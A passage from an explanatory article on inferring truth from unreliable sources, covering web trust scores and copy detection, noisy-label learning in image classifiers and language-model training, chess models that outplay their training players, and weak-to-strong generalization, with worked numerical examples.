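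Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya, and two don't mention it. But the extractors misread some pages and skip others. If we count each page-extractor pair as a separate source, USA and Kenya get 12 votes each.

### The multi-layer model

The model has four sets of unknowns: what each page contains, which value of each fact is true, how reliable each source is, and how good each extractor is. Two numbers describe an extractor. Its recall *R* is the probability that it reports a claim that is on the page, and *Q* is the probability that it reports a claim that isn't.

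As in Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the computer starts from a guess and repeatedly re-estimates each set from the others. By default, every source starts with a reliability of 0.8, and every extractor with *R* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.2. Each round has four steps.

1. **Page contents.** An extractor that reports a claim multiplies the odds that the claim is on the page by *R*/*Q*. An extractor that doesn't report it multiplies them by (1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*).
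2. **True values.** A source with reliability *A* adds ln(*nA*/(1 − *A*)) to the score of the value it gives, where *n* is the number of possible wrong values. The computer first multiplies this amount by the probability from step 1 that the claim is on the page. The probability of each value is proportional to *e* raised to its total score.
3. **Source reliability.** This is the average probability that the source's claims are true. Each claim counts in proportion to the probability that it is really on the page.
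4. **Extractor quality.** An extractor's precision is the average probability that the claims it reports are on the page. Its recall is the share of all claims on the pages that it reports. The computer calculates *Q* from these two figures.

The model gives each source a single reliability, which is cruder than the error table in Dawid and Skene's model. It also assumes that every fact has one true value and that all wrong values are equally likely.

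Suppose three pages seem to disagree about where a painter was born. A careful extractor has *R* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.05, and a sloppy one has *R* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.25. Before looking at the reports, we give each claim even odds of being on its page.

| Page | Careful extractor | Sloppy extractor | Probability that the claim is on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lyon | Lyon | 97% |
| B | Geneva | no report | 92% |
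| C | no report | Geneva | 17% |

For page C, the sloppy extractor's report doubles the odds that the page makes the claim, but the careful extractor didn't report it, which multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.95. The resulting odds are 0.21 to 1, a probability of 17%, so the sloppy extractor probably misread the page.

If there are ten possible wrong birthplaces and every page has a reliability of 0.8, the probability is 56% for Geneva and 35% for Lyon. Suppose we then compare the pages' other facts with the rest of the web, and this raises the reliability of pages A and C to 0.9 and lowers that of page B to 0.5. Lyon then rises to 74% and Geneva falls to 17%.

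The misreading barely lowers page C's reliability. If the page has four other facts that are certainly on it and each have a 95% chance of being true, step 3 gives it a reliability of 92%. If Geneva had counted as a full claim, that figure would have dropped to 79%.

The extractors found only one triple on each of more than a billion pages, which is too little to judge a page by. One version of the method therefore merges sources with fewer than five triples into larger ones, which can be as large as a whole website. It also splits sources with more than 10,000 triples to save computing time.

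### Where outside knowledge comes in

The researchers first tried the model on artificial data, where they knew every answer. They created ten sources, each with 100 triples and a reliability of 0.7, and five mediocre extractors. The multi-layer model always had smaller errors than a single-layer model that treats each page–extractor pair as a source. As they added extractors, the single-layer model's estimates of source reliability got considerably worse, while the multi-layer model's stayed about as good.

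For the real data, the researchers took their answer key mainly from Freebase, a collaboratively built database of facts. They labelled a triple true if it was in Freebase, and false if Freebase had only other values for the same fact. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple out. They also labelled impossible triples false, such as one that gave an athlete's weight as more than 1,000 pounds. This gave 1.3 billion labelled triples, of which 11.5% were true.

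In some runs, the researchers also used Freebase to set a source's starting reliability, replacing the default with the share of the source's triples that were correct according to the answer key. The table gives the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the label, so lower is better.

| Starting point | Single-layer | Multi-layer | Multi-layer with merging and splitting |
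|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Answer key | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.059 |

The better starting point helped more than the better model. Without it, the results are weak, given that assigning every triple the same probability of 11.5% would produce an error of about 0.102. This comparison is approximate because the methods skipped between 5% and 15% of the triples. When both models started from default values, the multi-layer model was also no better than the single-layer model at ranking triples by probability. Part of the gain in the second row may come from using the same answer key for the starting point and the test.

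The method can run without any external check on individual claims, but its best results relied on one. Even the default version uses Freebase's list of predicates, such as nationality or date of birth, so it can only evaluate facts that fit them. It also assumes that sources are mostly right, with a starting value of 0.8. *Knowledge-Based Trust* doesn't specify which starting point produced the scores for the 119 million pages.

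These scores cover pages from which, by the model's estimate, at least five triples were correctly extracted. Under the same rule, 5.6 million websites received scores. The website scores peak at 0.8, and 52% of the sites score higher. This peak is hard to interpret because 0.8 is also the default score. If a claim appears on only one page, the formula in step 2 gives it a probability equal to that page's assumed reliability. A page with only such claims therefore keeps its default score, however many rounds the computer runs. The team sometimes ignored sources whose estimates never moved from the default.

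The researchers checked ten triples by hand from each of 100 random websites that scored above 0.9. A site passed if at least nine triples were true, nine were correctly extracted and nine were relevant to the site's topic, and if the facts were not trivial. A Hindi film site would fail for triviality if most of its triples only gave a film's language as Hindi. Eighty-five sites passed. The other 15 failed because of triviality, irrelevance or extraction errors, and none failed because of false claims. The researchers didn't check a random sample of low-scoring sites in the same way, so we can't tell how much better the high scorers were.

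Only 20 of the 85 good sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 2,000 random websites, PageRank and trust scores were almost unrelated. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

The model treats sources as independent, although websites often copy from each other. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) had already proposed a way to detect copying from the claims alone. Shared false values suggest copying, because independent sources will often agree on the one true value but rarely pick the same false value out of many.

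Suppose independent claims are false with probability ε, there are *n* possible false values, and a copier copies each value with probability *c*. Each fact on which two sources can be compared then multiplies the odds of copying by

- *c*/(1 − ε) + 1 − *c* if they share a true value
- *cn*/ε + 1 − *c* if they share a false value
- 1 − *c* if they differ.

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. One shared mistake counts about as much as 20 shared truths, since 1.2 to the 20th power is about 40.

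Two sites might list the birthplaces of the same ten painters and agree on eight. Before comparing the lists, we put the probability that one site copied the other at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If all eight shared values are true, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² = 0.043, a probability of 4%. If six are true and two are false, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁶ × 40.2² × 0.2² = 48, a probability of 98%.

Detecting copying requires knowing which values are false, and the sources are the only evidence for that. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating which sources copy from others and estimating which values are true. It gives probable copies less weight when it counts votes. In one of the paper's examples, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and three of the sources share errors through copying. Simple voting gets three of the five employers wrong. The algorithm at first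 also assigns an 87% probability to copying between the two best sources, because they agree on three researchers. Once it classifies those shared values as true, the probability falls to 18%, and it gets four employers right. Taking each source's reliability into account corrects the fifth.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting found the right authors for 71% of the 100 books. This rose to 79% when they estimated each store's reliability, 83% when they allowed for copying, and 87% when they did both. Popularity was again a poor guide, since a vote among only the ten most-copied stores got 58% right.

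The researchers also simulated groups of sources that collude to give the same false value. Against 25 other sources, 1,000 colluding sources could not change a single fact if they copied everything from one another. But six could change a fact if they copied only half of their other values and picked the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four could do it if one of them was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of their values from it.

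The 2015 team left out copy detection, which they considered not ready for billions of sources. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that copy detection can make truth finding ten to a hundred times slower.

### What became of trust scores

Google apparently did not adopt the score at the time, though it may have done so later. "This was research," a spokesperson told Computerworld, adding that the company had no specific plans to use it in its products. John Mueller of Google said in March 2015 that the score played no part in search rankings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Are Not Using Facts For Search Engine Ranking Now* (2015).

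*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models that look up documents and base their answers on them. The method puts the same questions to each source's documents, takes a weighted vote on the answers, resets each source's weight according to how often it agreed with the result, and repeats. For two politicians and one social media account, it estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while human fact-checkers' verdicts gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. However, it compared their claims with Google News results, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it works best where many fact-checking sources exist, so it may have relied partly on outside fact-checks. They expect it to struggle on specialized topics, where there is less to compare.

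*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates each source's score according to how its documents perform in answers. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts from preset weights, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a simulation with perfect feedback, government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 over ten queries. Blogs never appeared among the top five results, so their score could not rise from 0.50. These systems all choose documents when a user asks a question. Researchers have also attached web addresses to training documents so that the model itself can learn which sources are reliable.

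Berti-Equille, one of the inventors of the 2009 method, later tested it on language models in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026). The test used 13 AI agents, built on five base models, that answered the same 160 multiple-choice questions. Majority voting got 62% right, while two versions of the 2009 method got 53% and 57%. The largest group was six agents built on the same weak model, each right less than half of the time. When such a group dominates the vote, its shared mistakes are counted as correct, so a search for shared mistakes misses them.

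Berti-Equille's remedy ignores the estimated truth and counts each group of agents that share a base model, or that agree unusually often, as roughly one vote. This raised the score to about 72%. But in thousands of smaller groups of agents, the correction generally helped when the largest bloc was weaker than the rest and hurt when it was the strongest. She found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without labels. With just 20 labelled questions, picking the best single agent beat every method of combining answers on three of the four benchmarks.

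## Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

The methods described so far need several sources that answered the same question. Most image collections have only one label per picture, so a learner can only compare that label with the labels of similar pictures. If 70 out of 100 similar photographs are labelled "cat" and 30 "dog", a neural network can learn that such pictures usually show cats, and the 30 dog labels look like mistakes. This works when the mistakes are scattered, but not when they follow a pattern.

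Wrong answers among training labels are known as *label noise*. It comes in three main kinds:

- Random noise gives every image the same chance of a wrong label, and all wrong labels are equally likely.
- Class-dependent noise varies with the true class. A tiger is more likely to be labelled a cheetah than a CD player. Dawid and Skene's error tables describe noise of this kind.
- Example-dependent noise varies with the individual image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) mentions models in which images near the border between two classes, or from certain subgroups, get more wrong labels.

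### How much random noise a learner can overcome

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagined a customs official learning to recognize smugglers by sight. During training, colleagues search every traveller and report whether he is a smuggler, but each report is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The official has a list of *N* possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports.

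A rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers disagrees with a report when the rule is wrong and the report right, or the other way round. The probability of this is

*d*(1 − η) + (1 − *d*)η = η + *d*(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has *d* = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the reports. If η is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often, so with enough examples the official will find a good rule. But the differences shrink as η approaches one half. If 40% of the reports are wrong, a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 44% of the reports, while the correct rule disagrees with 40%.

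To get a rule that misjudges at most a share ε of travellers, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to have

*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, this is about 1,600 examples at a noise rate of 20%, 14,400 at 40% and 1.4 million at 49%. The official can even estimate η from the data, because the lowest disagreement rate among the rules will be close to it. He only has to assume that it is below one half. Above one half, the reports favour the opposite of the correct rule, which is the mirror-image problem again.

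With more than two classes, learners can tolerate more random noise, because the wrong labels are spread over several classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with *K* classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where the correct label is only as common as each wrong one.

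These guarantees don't extend to noise that depends on the example. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, where the right answer is "yes" for both. The rare kind makes up 10% of the items and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the common kind is mislabeled 48% of the time. The average noise rate is 49.2%, which is below one half. But the rule "yes for the common kind, no for the rare kind" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so it fits them better than the correct rule does, however many examples there are.

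### Memorizing labels and learning patterns

A neural network may have enough parameters to store every label, right or wrong. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced all the labels with random ones, and a network learned to reproduce 100% of them. On new images it was right 9.78% of the time, about as often as a random guess. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it was right 85.75% of the time. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

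A network may be able to help find the wrong labels in its training data, but only before it has memorized all the labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy on images held back from training peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they memorized the noise. This is probably because thousands of correctly labelled sevens all push the network in the same direction, while each random label is an exception that it has to learn separately.

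Correct labels can also be hard to learn. When Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting points for a single pass through real data, the networks consistently got many images right and some wrong.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added random ones. On MNIST they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Since a random label is right a tenth of the time, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit had about ten labels. The best network classified 91% of new digits correctly. With ten random labels per correct one, a network scored 85% on CIFAR-10. With five random labels per correct one, a network on ImageNet had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

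These results are less surprising if the network is learning which label is most common for each kind of image. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per correct one, making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to the level for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. The networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

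### Dropping suspicious labels

If networks learn patterns before exceptions, a label is more likely to be wrong when a half-trained network gives it a low probability. Such a label has a large loss (−ln *p*, where *p* is that probability). *Small-loss selection* therefore trains only on the images with the smallest losses.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, do this with two networks that have the same design but different random starting values. For each small batch of images:

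1. Both networks calculate their loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the images with the smallest losses. At first this means the whole batch, but over the first ten passes through the data the share falls to one minus the noise rate, for example to 55% if 45% of the labels are wrong.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other selected.

A network that trains on examples it selected itself could reinforce its own mistakes. Han and colleagues instead have two networks select examples for each other, which they compare to students checking each other's exam papers. But both networks learn from the same labels, so an error that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

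The method requires the noise rate, which the researchers knew because they had added the noise themselves. Accuracy depends heavily on how many images the networks drop. In one MNIST test with 45% noise, dropping 45% of the images gave an accuracy of 87.63%. Accuracy was 66.74% when the networks dropped 22.5% of the images, 97.89% when they dropped 56.25%, and 69.47% when they dropped 67.5%. Someone who didn't know the noise rate would probably need a set of checked labels to find the best setting.

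### Correcting the loss

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) keep every label but change how the training loss is calculated. Their method uses a table of how often each class is mislabeled as each other class, in effect a single Dawid and Skene error table for the whole data set. During training, it uses this table to convert the network's prediction of the true class into a prediction of the noisy label, and calculates the loss from that.

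Suppose there are only cats and dogs, and 30% of both have the wrong label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the label should be "cat" with probability

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

If the network has seen many similar pictures and 70% of them are labelled "cat", ordinary training would lead to frequency matching, and the network would give "cat" a probability of 0.7. With the correction, the best prediction is that all the pictures certainly show cats, because 70% of the labels would then be "cat". A single wrong label also does less damage. If the network is 99% sure that a picture shows a cat but the picture is labelled "dog", the ordinary loss is 4.6 and the corrected loss is 1.2.

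A method can estimate the flip rates from the noisy labels alone if every class has some "perfect examples", images that certainly belong to it. The method first trains an ordinary network to predict the noisy labels. If the network predicts the label "dog" with probability 0.3 for an unmistakable cat, the method estimates the flip rate from cat to dog as 30%. This only works if the network predicts the noisy labels accurately and the method finds the perfect examples without knowing the true labels. Patrini and colleagues call estimating these rates the bottleneck.

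Han and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. In the last row of the table, all the wrong labels for a class come from one other class.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 76.25% | 84.55% | 82.32% |
| 50% random | 48.87% | 59.83% | 74.02% |
| 45% from one class to another | 49.50% | 6.61% | 72.62% |

Loss correction scored highest when there was little noise, but in the last row it did worse than guessing, which would give 10%. On MNIST with the same noise it scored 0.24%, which is unlikely to be an accident. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to a bad estimate of the table the correction relied on. At a noise rate of 45%, a small error in the estimate could make the wrong class look like the right one, and the correction would then systematically swap the classes.

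### Counting errors in test sets

Confident learning is a 2019 method for finding wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied it to ten test sets that researchers use to compare models.

The method trains a network on part of the data and has it predict the labels of the rest, which it can't have memorized. From these predictions it estimates how many images of each true class have each label. It counts an image labelled "cat" as a likely dog if the network gives "dog" a probability at least as high as its average for images labelled "dog". If the method estimates that 5% of the labels are wrong, it flags the 5% of images whose given label looks least probable compared with the best alternative.

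Northcutt and colleagues then showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the two largest sets, they checked a sample and extrapolated.

| Test set | Flagged items that workers confirmed as errors | Errors as a share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 20% | 0.54% |
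| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure may be higher, because nobody checked the items that the method didn't flag. Workers confirmed errors in only about half of the flagged items, so deleting all of them would have removed many correct labels. Some of those correct labels belonged to unusual pictures, such as an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit or a small part of an antique sewing machine.

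### When the wrong labels follow a pattern

A made-up example shows why all three methods struggle with systematic errors. A collection has 1,000 photographs of cats and 1,000 of dogs. Thirty of the cats are hairless, and the annotators labeled 27 of them as dogs but made no other mistakes. A network can learn that hairless cats have the label "dog" just as it learns any other pattern, and it will give "dog" a probability of about 90% for such pictures.

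Small-loss selection then keeps the 27 wrong labels, which have a loss of about 0.1, and removes the three correct ones first, because they have a loss of 2.3. Loss correction uses the average flip rate for all cats, 2.7%, so it lowers the network's probability that a hairless cat is a dog only from 90% to 89.7%. If confident learning flags any of the hairless cats' labels as wrong, it flags the three correct ones.

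Small-loss selection can also discard correctly labelled images because they are rare. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching on skin images with 20% example-dependent noise. In the largest class, correctly labelled images mostly had smaller losses than mislabelled ones. In two small classes, correctly labelled images had larger losses than most mislabelled images. Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image in both small classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero.

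*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proposes averaging each image's loss over the course of training and selecting images separately for each label. This should protect small classes, but it wouldn't help the three hairless cats, because they belong to a large class. The paper's theoretical argument for small-loss selection also assumes, roughly, that the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) gives another chance to images that the network has rarely selected, but cautiously, because mislabelled images are rarely selected too. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) suggests collecting several labels for rare images. The learner could then compare sources again, though this wouldn't help if most annotators mistook hairless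 cats for dogs.

Real label noise seems to be largely systematic, as Northcutt and colleagues concluded from their workers' answers. They also found that, on the mislabelled test images, larger networks agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. But in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments with random noise, larger networks were more robust. Tests with artificial noise can therefore give too favourable a picture. For more realistic tests, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* provides versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with paid workers' labels, including the mistakes.

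### Wrong answers in language-model training

Recent work has studied wrong labels in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way to fine-tune language models. The model writes out a solution, and a program rewards it if the final answer matches a stored one. Label noise here means some stored answers are wrong.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the stored answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. This is a harsh test because the training rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make. Up to a noise rate of 30%, most models did almost as well as with correct answers. Above that, results varied by model and subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% noise in mathematics and science, but on graph problems they got worse at 50%, as did Llama models.

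Llama also learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems almost as fast as the right ones. Small-loss selection relies on a difference in learning speed, so it probably wouldn't separate them well. Loss correction and confident learning both need a table of classes, which is an obstacle for open questions because they have no fixed list of possible answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared a standard training algorithm with five newer variants and found that none did noticeably better than the standard one on noisy data. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, models trained on noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving.

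The condition from the image experiments, that mistakes be scattered, probably carries over to language models better than the methods do. Scattered mistakes are easier to overcome than coherent errors in a text corpus or the habitual mistakes of a weaker model that supplies the labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also tested a method that needs no stored answers, rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers. The rewards rose sharply, but performance then dropped. All the votes came from the same model, so their errors were far from independent, and agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right.

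## A chess model that outplays the players it learned from

Weak chess players blunder often, but they don't all blunder in the same positions, so a model that imitates many of them can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such models. They say a model shows *transcendence* if it scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

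The researchers used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. In *Transcendence*, a companion article, Zhang and Malach (2024) put the average player's rating at around 1500. The researchers didn't give the models a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

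When a model plays, a program draws each move at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. The usual formula raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. In *low-temperature sampling*, τ is close to zero, and the program picks the most probable move almost every time.

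To rate the models, the researchers had them play 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 only about matched the players it learned from. Zhang and Malach got the idea for the study from an earlier program, Maia 1, which had reached about 1500 after training on games by players rated 1100 to 1200.

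The researchers also used Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the model capped at 1000 at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played Stockfish's first choice | Played one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points, despite the large jump in rating, because it was concentrated in a few positions. Changing the temperature hardly mattered in most positions, but it raised the chance of winning by more than five points in a few, probably the ones where weak players blunder.

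### Why the most probable move is a vote

Suppose that in every position the players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of five other moves 12% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies at temperature τ = 1 also chooses the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 96% at τ = 0.25, and approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this in three steps, assuming unlimited data and players who are all equally likely to face any given position.

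1. The best possible model gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it. This is frequency matching again.
2. At τ = 1, the model's expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. Imitation alone never produces transcendence.
3. As τ falls towards zero, the model's score approaches that of always playing the most probable move. If that strategy beats the best player, so does the model at every sufficiently low temperature.

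Always playing the most probable move amounts to taking a vote among the players, so it fails when the most popular move is a mistake. If 45% of players fall for the same tempting capture and only 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature to zero reduces the model's chance of playing the best move from 40% to 0%.

A model can outplay the players it learned from even if there was only one, provided he knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead. The players can also be specialists who each know very little. For example, ten players might each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise pick at random from 20 legal moves. Each would find the best move 14.5% of the time. In any position, the average of their probabilities would be 14.5% for the best move and 4.5% for each of the others, so the move with the highest average would always be the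 best one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because players rated 1500 don't play like 2000-rated players who make random mistakes, whereas players rated 1000 do play like 1500-rated players who make random mistakes. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Variety was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500, as their explanation predicts.

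This is weak evidence, since there were only three models and varied moves aren't the same as independent mistakes. All three models also ended up rated near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without being given the board position. Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" here to mean that low temperature removes errors, and they don't claim evidence that it lets a model find solutions beyond any human expert.

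### Three routes past the experts

A vote is only one way for a model to outdo its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three and tests each with simulated experts. They wrote about a fictional world of roughly 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Their short paragraphs contained sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." After training, the model had to complete such sentences correctly.

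The chess models worked by **averaging out the errors** of the players they learned from. This approach assumes that all experts write about the same subjects, that the test stays within those subjects, and that the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a random set of correct facts and replaced the rest with random errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a fine-tuned GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) completed over 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled at τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

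**Selecting the right expert.** Here the experts write about different things, and each writes more about what he knows. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so that each averages 70% over both. If the specialist writes 80% of the texts in each field, 82% of the claims there are true, and a model that matches frequencies already beats both authors at τ = 1. If both write equally often about everything, the figure is 70% and the advantage disappears. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires a positive average of

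(*a*'s score − *b*'s score) × (*a*'s share of the texts − *b*'s share)

over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different accuracy *s* in each area. An expert wrote down a fact they came to with probability α*s* + 1 − α. At α = 1, an expert who is right 90% of the time in one area and 1% of the time in another includes 90% of the facts from the first and 1% from the second. At α = 0.8, the same expert includes 92% and 21%. With enough experts, the model got almost everything right even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and its accuracy rose with α. They present this as the approach to use when non-experts share misconceptions. But they describe making wrong facts by swapping in another name of the same type, and don't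 say that the experts shared the same wrong names. The experiment may therefore have tested scattered errors again, this time from better-informed experts.

**Combining knowledge.** In the last route, no single expert knows the answer. Suppose the question is which award a film's screenwriter received. One expert knows who wrote the screenplay and another knows which award that person received, so the model has to combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that it will learn to do this if it prefers simple solutions and has seen enough two-step examples, because storing the single facts and a rule for combining them eventually takes less space than storing every combination.

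They trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts whose steps both fell within one expert's area. On questions that crossed two experts' areas, the model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a shortcut based on how often names occur. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate name first, it got over 60%, but then each step was a question that some expert could answer. The experts in this experiment made no mistakes, so the result shows that a model can combine correct claims from different sources, but not what happens when some claims are false.

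### One weak teacher

A vote can't help when every label comes from the same source, because the wrong labels then repeat that source's habitual mistakes. A student that fits the labels well will learn those mistakes too.

A team at OpenAI studied this case with small language models as teachers and large ones as students. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what would happen if people had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student turns out better than its teacher. To measure how much better, they also trained the large model on correct answers and calculated

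performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes/no questions about language, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

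| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | clear gains, mostly for larger students |
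| Preferred answers | about 10% | a further 10 to 20 percentage points |

Burns and colleagues tried a different remedy for each task, and none worked on every task. For the language questions, they added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where the teacher disagrees. For chess, they trained a chain of models, each a little larger than the one that taught it. For the preference task, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences.

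They attribute the gains to what the student already knows from pretraining. It has a good idea of, for example, which sentence follows from which, so it needs the teacher's labels mainly to learn which question to answer. The student therefore has many more sources than the one teacher, and most of them are human authors.

### Does the student learn the teacher's mistakes?

The student does copy the teacher's errors to some extent. With unlimited data, a student that fit the labels perfectly would copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues found signs of this copying even with limited data. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding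 that moment requires correct answers. Researchers saw the same rise and fall in image classifiers that were memorizing wrong labels.

Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. The confidence term reduced this copying. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

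That last result may not carry over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on human text has had much practice predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, while their students had no particular practice imitating small language models. The tests may also have been too easy, because the pretraining texts probably contained many similar questions with good human answers.

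Later theory has tried to explain when the student escapes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) starts from a bound in earlier work:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

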